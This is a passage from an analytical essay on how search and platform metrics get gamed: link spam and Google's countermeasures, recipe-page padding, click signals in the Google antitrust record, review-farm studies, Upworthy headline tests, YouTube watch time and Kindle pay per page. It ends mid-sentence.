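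Some writers tried to earn links that people would give freely. A recipe site might publish a table that converts cups to grams for fifty ingredients, and other food writers would link to it because it is useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan want a scoring rule to encourage this kind of effort. The same incentive also produces surveys and provocative lists that appeal to bloggers and journalists more than to cooks, most of whom can't give links.

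A buyer can even get honest links without any writing. When a village bakery closes and its web address lapses, the local newspaper's links to that address remain. Whoever registers the address next can put a casino site there, and the links that sincerely recommended the bakery will then lead to the casino. Google added this practice to its published spam policies in March 2024, under the name "expired domain abuse".

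### J.C. Penney and the little black dress

In February 2011, *The New York Times* reported that the American department-store chain J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches as general as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search expert the newspaper asked to investigate found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "casual dresses" or "little black dress" linked directly to Penney's main page for dresses. Many of the sites had nothing to do with clothes. Penney said it had not authorised the links, and it dismissed its search consultants.

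Google then demoted the company by hand. For "Samsonite carry on luggage", Penney dropped from first place to 71st in about two hours.

The Week's *J.C. Penney's 'tawdry' search scam* collected reactions. Matt Rosoff of *Business Insider* thought "tens of thousands" of sites were doing the same thing. He also noticed that the *Times* had titled its article "The Dirty Little Secrets of Search" in print but had started the web title with "Search Optimization", a phrase people might search for.

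Penney does sell dresses, so a shopper who clicked on the first result may have been content with it. Castillo and Davison warn against treating spam as the opposite of quality, since a good page can also use spam techniques. When a reasonable result holds a position it bought, this mainly harms other shops, which lose places they would have had, and shoppers who take first place as a sign of wide approval. Such manipulation is also hard to detect from complaints, because few people complain about a result that sells what they searched for.

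### Trusted pages, the nofollow tag and Penguin

One response was to change where the surfer goes when she gets bored. In TrustRank, a method that researchers from Stanford and Yahoo published in 2004, she always jumps back to one of a few sites, as in the variation that Brin and Page had suggested. People have checked these sites by hand. The sites they link to receive some trust, the next sites along the chain of links receive less, and so on.

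With this change, boosting pages no longer get any score for existing, so the formula simplifies to x = λ/(1 − d²), and a farm of any size scores zero if no outside pages link to it. If some score does flow in from outside, the target can still multiply it by about 3.6 by exchanging links with one boosting page, but adding more such pages doesn't increase the multiple.

Under TrustRank, a spammer needs a link from a trusted site or from a site close to one. This makes mass-produced pages nearly worthless and links on respected sites more valuable. It also hurts honest newcomers, because a good recipe site without such links scores as low as a link farm.

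#### Links that don't count

Spammers got free links from respected sites by posting them in blog comments. In January 2005, Google announced that links with the attribute *rel="nofollow"* would get no credit in its rankings, and Yahoo and MSN Search supported the change. Blog software would add the attribute to every link in a comment automatically, so most bloggers wouldn't have to do anything. The attribute denied spammers the ranking benefit of these links without penalizing the linked sites.

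Willison's *rel=“nofollow”* (2005), posted the day before the announcement, was optimistic, but it included the blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of hitting an undefended site. Pilgrim was right. In 2019 Google turned off comments on its own blog for website owners. Most of the comments there had been off-topic or spam, according to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*.

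The tag reduced the reward for a comment, but a program can post comments automatically with almost no effort. Checking whether a blog uses the tag may well take more effort than posting there anyway, and a few readers might still click. The tag therefore protected the ranking better than it protected the blogs. It also discarded some good evidence, because a reader who recommends a better pancake recipe in a comment no longer helps that recipe to rank.

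#### Links that count against a site

In April 2012 Google went further with an update called Penguin, which lowered the rank of sites it believed were breaking its guidelines, for example through link schemes. Links a site had paid for could now harm it. Some owners asked bloggers to remove links they had once worked to get. That October, Google released a tool for disowning links.

Penalties make sabotage possible, though. If bad links lower a site's rank, a frying-pan shop can buy some that point to its competitor's site. Google reduced this risk in 2016 with a version of Penguin that mostly ignores spam links instead of demoting the site they point to. But a buyer whose links Google ignores loses only what he paid for them, so he may as well try another seller. I don't see a way to avoid both problems as long as the search engine can't identify who placed a link.

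Sellers responded by making paid links look more like ordinary ones. They offered a single link in the middle of an article instead of a list at the bottom of a page, placed it on a site with some real readers, and varied the link text instead of repeating the same sales phrase. Somebody had to write an article around each link, so measures against the crudest link spam increased the demand for articles like the one about frying pans, which are more pleasant to read than a spam comment about pharmaceuticals and harder to recognise as advertising.

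### How much links count now

Google's employees have said for years that links matter less than they used to. Search Engine Land's *Links are not a top 3 Google Search ranking factor* reports that in September 2023 Google's Gary Illyes said links were important but had not been among the top three factors "for some time". He mentioned a site that ranked highly on its content with no links. In April 2024 he told a conference in Bulgaria, "We need very few links to rank pages". TheDomains' *Are links no longer important to Google* (2024) adds that he confirmed the remark online but said he shouldn't have made it, and that one commenter called the remark "patently false".

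Illyes's sentence may mean that links have little weight, or that a few links are enough, which would make each of those few quite valuable. Google has a reason to play links down, because people who think links are worthless won't buy them. Consultants who sell link-building have a reason to play them up.

Google's Pandu Nayak testified in the American government's antitrust case against the company that its search engine uses "maybe over a hundred signals", according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*. PageRank was among them, but he thought the most important signal was perhaps the document itself.

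The most specific account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit of notes on a conversation, not sworn testimony. Kim named three fundamental signals for judging whether a page is relevant to a query: links, the words on the page, and clicks, including how long visitors stay. PageRank feeds a separate score for page quality. This needn't contradict Illyes, because the notes give no weights and the three signals are only one part of the final ranking.

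Kim's notes also describe PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source". That sounds much more like TrustRank than the 1998 formula, in which every page counted as a source. If the description is accurate, Google dropped the part of PageRank that made link farms profitable, but a link from a respected site is still worth buying.

In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, the judge in the case called PageRank a key quality signal. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* describes it as one input among many, and says Google's expert witness stated that most of the quality signal comes from the page itself. But in the passage of the ruling that the SEO site Hobo reproduces, those words are part of a question the plaintiffs asked the expert, so they are weak evidence about links. Search Engine Roundtable cautions that the court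 documents may not describe how Google Search works today, and that some of their statements come from people outside Google.

In a survey by the SEO firm Zyppy, available in September 2026, practitioners rated links from highly trusted domains and from pages on the same topic among the strongest ranking factors. They also rated spam links among the most harmful, although Google says it ignores most of them. These are opinions from people who often can't isolate the effect of one link, but they are enough to keep people buying links without clearer evidence. One respondent reported that a client's visibility in ChatGPT quadrupled in the week after a Reuters article mentioned and linked to the client. A single case can't show that the link was the cause, but sellers can use it to promote links as a way to become more visible in chatbots.

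## How do pages written for search engines differ from pages written for readers?

Jennifer Dziura, who runs an online shop, writes her personal blog for people. The shop's blog is full of search phrases and AI-generated text meant to attract Google users looking for Mother's Day gifts or gnome decorations, and she says people don't read the words on it. Pixel Envy's *Inhuman Writing for Google Is Eating the Web* quotes the case from a 2023 report by Mia Sato of the technology site The Verge.

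Most writers publish one page for both search engines and readers. It has to rank well and then satisfy the reader, so what writers believe about the ranking can affect how they write.

### Question headings, repeated phrases and author boxes

Sato's *How Google perfected the web* (The Verge, January 2024) describes the style of pages written for search engines. One sign of it is a series of headings phrased as questions. In a 2024 Marketplace interview, *Google Search may be the most powerful arbiter of internet content*, she gave the example of an article on changing a tyre that has sections called "What is a tire?" and "Why do I need to change the tire?" A reader with a flat tyre doesn't need the first section, but some people may type that question into Google.

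Some writers take questions for their pages from "People Also Ask", a panel in Google's search results. The Canadian food writer Sean Bromilow told Sato that he responded to the panel by adding a list of questions, including "Are cucamelons a GMO?", to his page on cucamelons.

Pages written for search engines also often repeat the searcher's own words. Sato wanted to know whether divorce papers are public in New York, and found her exact phrase on site after site, many of them run by law firms. Google put extracts from two of these sites at the top. One said the records are not public, and the other said every divorce is a matter of public record. Sato also spoke to a freelance writer with no legal training who writes articles for such firms. The writer searches health department records for nursing homes that have broken the rules, then names the home and the offence in a blog post, because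 worried families will search for those words.

A page can have all these features and still fail the reader. Current Affairs' *How SEO Is Gentrifying the Internet* (2020) describes an explainer on whether cats can eat blueberries. The explainer ran to nearly 850 words without answering the question, even though its title matched the search, a heading promised a direct answer, and it quoted a vet at length.

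Author boxes, which describe an article's writer, are a newer habit. In December 2022, Google added "experience" to expertise, authoritativeness and trust as qualities it looks for when it assesses content, a list known as E-E-A-T. Publishers, including The Verge, began to print longer accounts of their writers' credentials. But in the terms of Hardt and colleagues, a biography is easier to change than the experience it claims. In November 2023, *Sports Illustrated* was caught publishing articles under the names of AI-generated authors, whose biographies listed hobbies.

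Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* says that E-E-A-T is not a ranking factor and that site owners shouldn't focus on the idea that it is. This may be literally true but still misleading, because Google pays people to rate its results, tells them to consider E-E-A-T, and uses their ratings to tune and test the ranking.

Most of these features can also help readers. Valerie Stimac Bailey, a travel blogger, puts a table of contents at the top of her long guides, so a reader who only wants to know where to see caribou in Alaska can go straight to that section. Google also shows the table's entries as links in its results, which bring her some of her visitors.

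Sato also ran one of her own published articles through Semrush, an SEO tool that grades text. It recommended a longer headline, marked a six-sentence paragraph as too long and flagged words such as "invariably". After she had changed enough to clear the warnings, she thought the article read like an AI summary of itself. The test covered only one article and one tool. It shows what Semrush recommends, not what Google rewards, but recommendations alone can change how people write.

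### Why does the recipe come last?

The recipe page that opens with an essay is probably the best-known example of writing for search engines. People explain the essay in at least four ways: bloggers think Google rewards long pages, they think it rewards time spent on the page, they want more room for advertisements, or their readers enjoy the stories.

The belief that longer pages rank higher explains why a recipe page is long, but not why the cook has to scroll to reach the recipe. A history of the pancake would add just as many words if it came after the recipe.

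The belief that search engines reward reading time better explains why the essay comes before the recipe, because a cook who has to scroll past it stays a little longer. Advertising explains both the essay's length and its position. Many blogs earn money each time an advertisement appears on a visitor's screen, and the advertisements sit between paragraphs, so an essay above the recipe makes room for several that most visitors will scroll past. Blogs would have this motive even if length and reading time didn't affect search rankings.

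Food blogs probably put stories above recipes partly out of tradition and partly because some readers enjoy them. Cookbooks did the same long before the web, and many food blogs began as diaries. The same page has to serve regular followers, who may come for the writer, and people arriving from Google, who may want the oven temperature.

Many of these pages now have a "jump to recipe" button, which is weak evidence for choosing between the explanations. A cook who uses it skips the essay and its advertisements, so the blogger loses reading time and some income. But the words stay on the page for search engines to count and for anybody who likes them to read. The button therefore fits a belief that search engines reward length, or a fondness for stories, better than it fits the other two explanations. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a blogger may offer the button only because competitors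 do.

The bloggers' own accounts suggest mixed motives. An SEO seller told Stimac Bailey that her tables of contents should open automatically. She keeps them closed because she likes the look of her site, and she told Sato that she doesn't care if this hurts her time on site, advertising views or bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave after one page). Her list combines supposed ranking signals with advertising income, and a blogger has little reason to separate them when the same long page is supposed to help both.

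Bromilow is unusually open about writing for search engines. In a post about savoury pancakes, he tells readers that he dropped the Canadian "u" from "savoury" because more people search for the American spelling, and he believes this makes Google more likely to find the recipe. The change doesn't harm readers and may well help them find the page.

### Is length a ranking signal?

Google's employees have repeatedly denied that word count affects ranking. In 2019, somebody wanted a tool to count the words on top-ranked pages, and Google's John Mueller replied, "Word count is not a ranking factor," adding, "Save yourself the trouble," according to Search Engine Roundtable. In August 2022, Google published a list of warning signs that a site was writing for search engines first. One was writing to a particular length because of a rumour that Google preferred it, and the company added, "No, we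 don't" (Google, 2022). Search Engine Roundtable also reports Mueller saying that when people at Google discuss word count, they are talking about upper limits.

Length may still help indirectly. Google's starter guide says that length alone doesn't matter for ranking, but that a page with more varied words has more chances to appear in search because it contains more keywords. A pancake page that also discusses buttermilk, freezing and cast-iron pans can turn up in searches for all three.

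Google decided to cut its SEO Starter Guide from over 8,500 words to about 3,000, mainly because much of it repeated other pages. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google SEO Starter Guide To Be Cut In Half*, Google's Gary Illyes expected the guide to rank lower afterwards because it would have less content. He may have meant that it would match fewer searches. A blogger who read his remark could understandably decide to keep extra material, such as a story about a grandmother. The guide now tells people not to worry about length, in a fairly new section that Google (2024) announced that February.

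Some evidence on page length comes from people who sell SEO advice. According to the Content Marketing Institute, quite a few tests have found that pages of 1,000 to 2,000 words seem to rank higher. It adds that length may not be the cause, for example because longer articles may be better researched and attract more links. Bruce Clay's *Is Google Looking for a Minimum Word Count on Webpages?* promotes a tool that uses current search results to calculate the range of words a page supposedly needs to compete.

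A tool that recommends the average length of top-ranking pages can reinforce the false belief that adding words improves a page's rank. Suppose a search engine ignores length and ranks recipe pages only by their links. Ten professional sites have many links and publish 1,800-word pages on their consultants' advice, while ninety amateur sites have few links and publish 600-word pages. The professional pages take the top ten places, so longer pages rank higher even though length has no effect. An amateur who follows the tool's recommendation triples the length of her page without changing its rank.

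She may not conclude that the advice was wrong, since her page might have fallen if she hadn't followed it, or the effect might take months. If other sites happen to link to her that year, her rank will rise and she may credit the extra words. Her mistake is a causal Goodhart failure, like that of the editor who ordered 800 words from everyone, but here the writer makes it instead of the gatekeeper.

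Writers optimise for the proxy they think the gatekeeper uses, whether or not it does. In the example, the padding wastes the cook's time and gains the writer nothing. Length was never in the ranking formula, so the engineers couldn't stop the padding by taking length out. They could only persuade writers that length doesn't matter, and writers know that a search engine has reasons to keep its signals secret. When Sato asked Google about specific tactics, its spokesperson declined to discuss them, saying that detailed guidance might make creators lose sight of the advice to write for people.

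### What the court record shows about clicks

Writers had a better reason for their distrust after October 2023, when Pandu Nayak described Navboost, a system that learns from clicks, in his antitrust testimony. In 2019, Illyes had publicly dismissed theories about dwell time and click rates as made up.

According to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, Navboost dates from 2005 or earlier and stores the clicks people made on each query's results over the past 13 months. Before 2017 it went back 18 months. It keeps separate data for mobile phones and for different places, and it can't help with pages that nobody has clicked on. Navboost helps narrow a large set of candidate pages to a smaller one that other systems then rank. Nayak called it one of Google's important signals, but when asked whether it was the only core algorithm that retrieves results,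 he said "no, absolutely not."

Trial exhibits also describe a related system, Glue, which collects clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes on other parts of the results page. One slide compares about a million human ratings with about 100 billion clicks. In its example, the clicks showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title too low for searches that begin with "dr". There were about a million relevant cases in the clicks but only a couple in the ratings.

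Google's engineers also knew that clicks were a flawed measure. The same presentation says that showing results people want to click "is NOT the ultimate goal of web ranking", because it would promote clickbait and appealing but irrelevant pages. Google's main measure of search quality comes from about 16,000 human raters, and the company calls it "an approximation of user utility". This measure is also a proxy, and internal documents say the raters may not understand technical queries.

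Dwell time appears in the exhibits as the "long click", a click after which the searcher doesn't quickly return to the results. According to a 2016 slide, Google measures long clicks, weighted by position, when it tests ranking changes on real users. Using dwell time to evaluate a new formula doesn't necessarily mean that an individual page rises when its visitors stay longer. But the unsworn notes of the call with HJ Kim include how long visitors stay as part of the click signal.

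In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), Judge Amit Mehta asks whether user behaviour also affects which pages Google keeps in its index. Nayak replies that Google wants to keep pages that people have found useful, but also many that nobody has interacted with, because they may answer a rare query. He adds that the average document size has gone up at various times "for whatever reason", so the same storage holds fewer documents. That size includes code as well as words, so his remark is only weak evidence of padding.

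Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He treated user data as a major advantage and found that Google collects as much of it in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Both opinions support the view that clicks are valuable for ranking, but neither contains a formula writers could use.

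#### The leaked documentation

In May 2024, over 2,500 pages of Google's internal documentation became public. The SEO specialists Rand Fishkin and Mike King published the first detailed readings. The documents describe about 14,000 attributes, or fields of stored data, and some of the names refer to clicks, such as "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks". Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated, incomplete or out of context.

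The warning was reasonable, though it was also convenient for Google. The documentation lists what Google's systems can store about a page, but it gives no weights and often doesn't show whether the ranking uses a field. The field names that mention clicks fit the testimony on Navboost, so they are more credible than names that appear only in the leak. SEO writers have treated many of the other fields as ranking factors too, but some may be left over from experiments.

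#### Would an essay raise dwell time?

The record proves that Google uses clicks in ranking and has measured long clicks. It does not show that delaying readers improves a page's rank, although SEO writers commonly infer from it that a writer should keep visitors on the page.

An essay above a recipe could instead lower the page's ranking. Suppose one cook opens a recipe with no essay, finds the ingredients immediately and leaves the page open for an hour. Another opens a recipe with an essay, gives up halfway through it and returns to the search results in ten seconds. If Google rewards long clicks, the essay puts the second page at a disadvantage. An essay would help only if it delayed cooks who would otherwise have gone back quickly, rather than annoying them into leaving even sooner.

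Clicks also provide little evidence of demand for pages that nobody has written. If all ten recipes on the first page of results begin with an essay, people will click on them and cook from them, and will look satisfied in the data. Some may have preferred a recipe without an essay, but the first page didn't include one.

### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) measured what search rankings contained. They chose product reviews because many reviewers earn commission through affiliate links, and so profit from a high rank even if they have never handled the product.

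The researchers took product categories from two public lists and made 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each from Startpage (a privacy service that passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. They analysed 6.6 million results in all. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study effectively covers two commercial rankings.

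For comparison, they put the same queries to ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages with a simple formula based on the words in them. They also examined 79 million English-language pages from that collection directly, as a sample of the wider web. A program classed a page as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "top picks", and it was correct about 79% of the time.

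| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classed as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| Wider web sample | 2.35% | 7% |

The gap between 29% and 2.35% can mislead, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and most of the web is not reviews. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison because it answered the same queries, but it also found fewer reviews. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that affiliate links rise in proportion to reviews. If ChatNoir had returned reviews as often as Google did, about 25% of its results would have had affiliate links, compared with Google's 29%. If it had returned them as often as Bing did, the figure would have been about 27%, compared with Bing's 42%. By this rough estimate, a preference for reviews explains most of Google's excess over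 ChatNoir but well under half of Bing's.

The search engines may not be the only cause of the remaining difference. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that writers optimise for live search engines, especially Google and Bing, and not for a little-known research tool like ChatNoir. ChatNoir's simple formula may therefore return less spam partly because nobody tries to game it. It would probably lose that advantage if millions of shoppers started using it.

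#### What higher-ranked pages had in common

On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer text and more headings relative to their length. They were also easier to read and more repetitive. Many of the correlations with rank were about 0.99, which looks like near-perfect knowledge of how to rank.

But each correlation is between 20 averages, one for each position in the results, and averaging hides nearly all the variation between pages. Suppose the average page at rank 1 has 1,870 words and the average falls by 30 words with each rank, to 1,300 at rank 20. Suppose also that page lengths at each rank have a standard deviation of 1,500 words. The correlation between rank and length is then only about 0.11 for individual pages, and rank accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in length. Averaging 10,000 pages at each rank almost cancels out the individual differences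 and raises the correlation between the 20 averages to about 0.996.

These figures are invented, but they show how a very weak tendency can produce a very high correlation. Bevendorff and colleagues say that their averages can't predict where a single page will rank. When they predicted rank from length instead, length made almost no difference. A blogger who read only the headline correlation might add 500 words to her pancake page without improving its rank.

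The researchers' measures of quality also need some care. One measure of repetition is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Long texts tend to score lower because they keep reusing words like "the" and "pan", so part of the repetition may be due to length. The researchers also treat simple language as a possible sign of mass production, but a cook may prefer a recipe that is easy to read. They quote a warning from the computer scientist Justin Zobel that research on search engines is itself exposed to Goodhart's law, because user satisfaction is so hard to measure.

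Bevendorff and Wiegmann got better evidence about quality by classifying the most frequently appearing sites by hand. Of 45 such sites in Google's results, they judged only one to be an authentic review site that runs real tests. Fourteen were magazines, seven were "review farms" that produce shallow lists in bulk, and four were outright spam. Most of the rest were web shops. Spam accounted for 14 of 62 sites on Bing and 19 of 62 on DuckDuckGo. The two raters agreed on about three quarters of the sites. They disagreed mostly about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, or a review farm or spam, and in those cases they chose the more favorable label.

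Magazines were also the most common kind of site to enter the top group for the first time. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a hint that a respected publication can profit from adding a low-quality review section. The publisher's reputation acts as a proxy for the quality of the reviews, which damage that reputation.

#### Did Google get worse?

Over that year, Google's results improved somewhat on affiliate spam. The number of affiliate links on its most heavily monetised pages dropped sharply after September 2022 and again after two later updates, but rose slowly in between. The number on Bing's fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, from a much higher level. Some spam sites vanished within two weeks of a Google update, and most of those identified had stopped working by the end of that period.

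But the variety of words on the pages declined in all three search engines, so Bevendorff and colleagues think overall text quality may not have improved. They describe the year as a constant struggle in which spam repeatedly entered and left the results. Their data end in September 2023 and cover only one commercial kind of search, so they can't show whether Google has become worse in general or for recipe searches.

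### Do readers notice the difference?

Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski (2022) asked people to judge medical pages in *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?* They collected 1,059 results for 15 health queries, such as acne and epilepsy, and ran a program that looks for 21 signs of optimisation, mostly in a page's code. The program classed 337 pages as clearly optimised and 200 as clearly not. The researchers left out 507 that were "probably optimised".

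Fifty members of the public rated screenshots of 100 optimised pages and 100 others on scales from 0 to 100. Eleven medical librarians, acting as experts, rated 110 of the same pages in the same way. For expertise, the public gave the optimised pages an average of 70 and the others 76, while the librarians gave them 67 and 77. The optimised pages ranked higher in Google's results, at an average position of 35 compared with 41.

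The difference was statistically significant only for expertise, and only just (p = 0.044). It was not significant for trustworthiness, objectivity, transparency, familiarity, understandability or relevance. If the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be about 30%, so the expertise result justifies further study but doesn't establish a difference.

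Even if the difference is real, optimisation may not have caused it. Commercial publishers such as drug companies wrote 36% of the optimised pages but only 15% of the others, which came largely from clinics, doctors' offices and non-commercial bodies. The program also classed every page from a known news site as optimised. Readers may have been reacting to the publisher rather than to the optimisation.

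The choice of pages is also a problem, because all of them had already reached roughly the first seven pages of Google's results. A page without even a proper title tag needs some other strength to rank that high, such as a university hospital's name or good information. Weak pages mostly wouldn't appear unless they were optimised. The unoptimised pages in such a sample could therefore be better on average even if optimisation never changed a word that readers see.

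In their comments, people complained most often about advertisements when discussing the objectivity of optimised pages. But they also praised those pages more often for a clear structure (12 favourable comments and two unfavourable, compared with eight and five for the other pages).

### When optimisation helps the reader

Some optimisation simply tells people what a page contains. The starter guide recommends clear titles, descriptions of images and words that readers use. Somebody who knows about food may search for "charcuterie" and a beginner for "cheese board", so a writer who uses both terms can reach both readers. Image descriptions also help people who use screen readers. Sato credits Google with pushing sites to load faster and work better on phones.

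Google says SEO is useful when a writer applies it to content made for people, but that content made mainly for search traffic is "strongly correlated" with content that searchers find unsatisfying. It published no figures with that claim. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the writer's intentions, which neither a reader nor a ranking formula can detect.

When the writer of a good page ignores search engines, readers may also end up on worse pages. Bromilow found that websites were confusing korarima, or Ethiopian cardamom, with black cardamom, which looks similar but tastes different. For a while, he says, even the first picture in Google's image results showed the wrong plant. He wanted to correct the mistake, but the people who most needed the correction were searching for the wrong thing. They might never find his page if he left out their search terms, but using those terms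 risked repeating the error.

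## What happened when platforms rewarded clicks and reading time?

Publishers that got their readers from social media knew much more about what the gatekeeper rewarded than those that relied on search, at least until the platform changed what it rewarded, because they could test a headline in an afternoon. A food blogger who adds 500 words to rank higher on Google may wait months for a result and never learn whether the words caused it.

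Platforms changed what they rewarded several times. YouTube replaced clicks with viewing time in 2012, Amazon began to pay some authors by the page read in 2015, and Facebook turned to comments and shares in 2018. Each company was trying to correct a fault in an earlier proxy.

### Twenty-five headlines for one story

Upworthy, an American website started in 2012, looked for videos and articles that its staff thought deserved a larger audience and gave them new headlines. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early success with a video whose original caption gave only the speaker's name and his subject, family. The founders gave it a new headline, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it drew 17 million views.

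Editors at Upworthy commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and chose the most promising to test. The site then showed each visitor one version of the headline and image at random and counted the clicks. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they had seen enough and usually published the winner. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 such tests from January 2013 to April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, covering about 538 million viewings and 8.2 million clicks.

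Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used these records to find out whether negative words attract clicks. After filtering, they kept 12,448 of 22,743 tests, with 53,699 headlines. All the headlines in a test introduced the same story, so differences in clicks couldn't come from some stories being grimmer than others. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

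These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the number of clicks per 10,000 viewers from 139 to about 142. The wording as a whole could matter far more. Two headlines for a story about a small girl and some cartoons both contained a negative word, but the one ending "But It Still Crushed Me" drew clicks from 1.10% of viewers and "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" drew clicks from 0.83%.

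No editor could have learned from a single test how a negative word affected clicks. On average, each version in the archive had about 3,600 viewers and 54 clicks. Chance would often raise or lower that count by seven, while a negative word would add only one click. Luck must also have helped many of the winning versions, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, so its editors hadn't settled on negative headlines.

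A fault probably disrupted the random assignment in 22% of the tests, according to the Upworthy Research Archive's website. The archive's team checked the problem with researchers from six studies that used the data, and found that it didn't materially affect any earlier result.

#### Why a headline test measures curiosity

Upworthy tested different headlines for the same article by counting clicks. Readers clicked before they had seen the article, so its quality couldn't affect the result.

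Suppose a recipe site tests two headlines on 10,000 people each. "Bake sourdough at 230°C, not 200°C" gets 80 clicks, and another 3,000 people learn the temperature without clicking. "You've been baking sourdough wrong" gets 150 clicks, and 100 of those readers leave annoyed. The vague headline wins the test partly because it is less useful, since readers who learn the temperature from the headline have less reason to click.

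Withholding information from a headline attracts clicks only up to a point. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias analysed 8,977 of the tests, scoring headlines for concreteness on a scale that gives "tomato" 5 and "idea" 1.62. More concrete headlines got more clicks in tests where the headlines were vague overall, but vaguer ones did better where the headlines were already very concrete. A publisher that cares only about clicks should therefore give readers some information, but not enough to satisfy them.

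Other publishers copied Upworthy's style. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Facebook announced in 2016 that it had changed its ranking to show fewer posts in styles people associated with Upworthy.

The style may have been losing its effect by then. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later stories had lower click rates, and they infer that its headlines worked best while they were new. By their estimate, a story that appeared one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, a much larger difference than any negative word made. But publication dates were not randomly assigned, so changes in the site's layout or visitors could explain some of the decline.

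### What the numbers told editors

The case for click data is that editors had often been wrong about their readers. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) tested simple and complex versions of *Washington Post* headlines in a survey experiment with 524 people. The odds that people would choose the simple version were 2.83 times as high. Editors can satisfy this preference without tricking anybody, but a journalist who enjoys complicated headlines might never notice it without such a test.

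Upworthy's founders could make a similar argument for their video. Its original caption gave strangers no reason to watch, and a livelier but still accurate one might have reached most of the same audience.

Newsrooms differ in how closely they follow the numbers. Upworthy's editors sometimes published a headline that had lost its test. The sociologist Angèle Christin compared web newsrooms in New York and Paris for *Metrics at Work* (2020). The American journalists often disregarded traffic figures and judged quality by the opinion of their peers. The French journalists followed the figures much more closely because they took them as a sign that their work mattered in public life. Caitlin Petre did fieldwork at *The New York Times*, Gawker Media and Chartbeat, a company that sells traffic dashboards to newsrooms. In *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), she argues that dashboards discipline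 journalists' work, partly through game-like features that make the numbers hard to ignore.

### From views to minutes

In early 2011 YouTube's engineers set a machine-learning program to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But according to VideoNuze, viewers often hopped quickly from one video to the next, partly because the program recommended videos that didn't suit them. A creator could get a view with a misleading preview picture without being penalised when the viewer left. In a 2012 post, YouTube gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of the result.

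On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to recommend videos by watch time, the minutes people spend watching. Views fell sharply, according to Business Insider, and one angry creator complained about having to go back to work. Later that year YouTube extended the change to its search results and reported "less clicking, more watching".

Accounts of the effect differ. YouTube said total viewing time rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Business Insider relayed a claim of a much larger rise, from one minute to four in about a year. YouTube had the most complete data, but it was defending its own decision.

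Average viewing time per video can rise without videos getting longer. Suppose a viewer abandons two videos after ten seconds each and watches a third for five minutes. Her average is about one minute and 47 seconds. If YouTube had suggested the third video straight away, her average would have been five minutes, even if no creator had changed anything. Most of the early rise could have come from better selection of existing videos.

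Some creators told YouTube they had responded by shortening their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, while others said they had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups they were mistaken. The ranking rewarded a video for its contribution to the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next, and a long video could lose viewers.

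Creators still had reason to make longer videos. If viewers watch an average of 75% of a four-minute video, each spends three minutes on it. If they watch only 40% of a 12-minute version, each spends almost five. Longer videos could also carry more advertising. For years, YouTube let creators place advertisements in the middle of a video only if it ran for at least ten minutes, a minimum it cut to eight in 2020. Because creators could have lengthened a video for the advertising, its length is ambiguous evidence of writing for the ranking, as it is for a recipe page.

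YouTube's argument for watch time was that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. This is more plausible for comedy than for instructional videos. In the viewing data, a cook who has to wait four minutes to learn whether to cover a pie dish looks the same as one who is enjoying the video.

### Books by the page

Amazon had a similar problem with Kindle Unlimited, which lets subscribers read as many e-books as they like for a monthly fee. Amazon pays the authors from a shared pool. Until July 2015, a self-published author received a fee whenever a subscriber got past 10% of a book, whatever its length. Some authors therefore offered very short books, as Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) explains. A reader gets past 10% of a 30-page booklet after three pages.

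Amazon then switched to paying authors for each page read. Fortune (2015) suggested that this could make the market for new books healthier, although it predicted that most authors would not admit it. Authors now earned little from a book that readers gave up on, and they no longer gained by splitting a novel into pieces.

The sums were small for each reader. News Sniffer's *Authors lose out again in Amazon pay-per-page scam*, a saved copy of a newspaper report, gives typical rates of about $1.30 per book before the change and 0.6 cents per page after it. At those rates, an author's income from one borrowed book would be:

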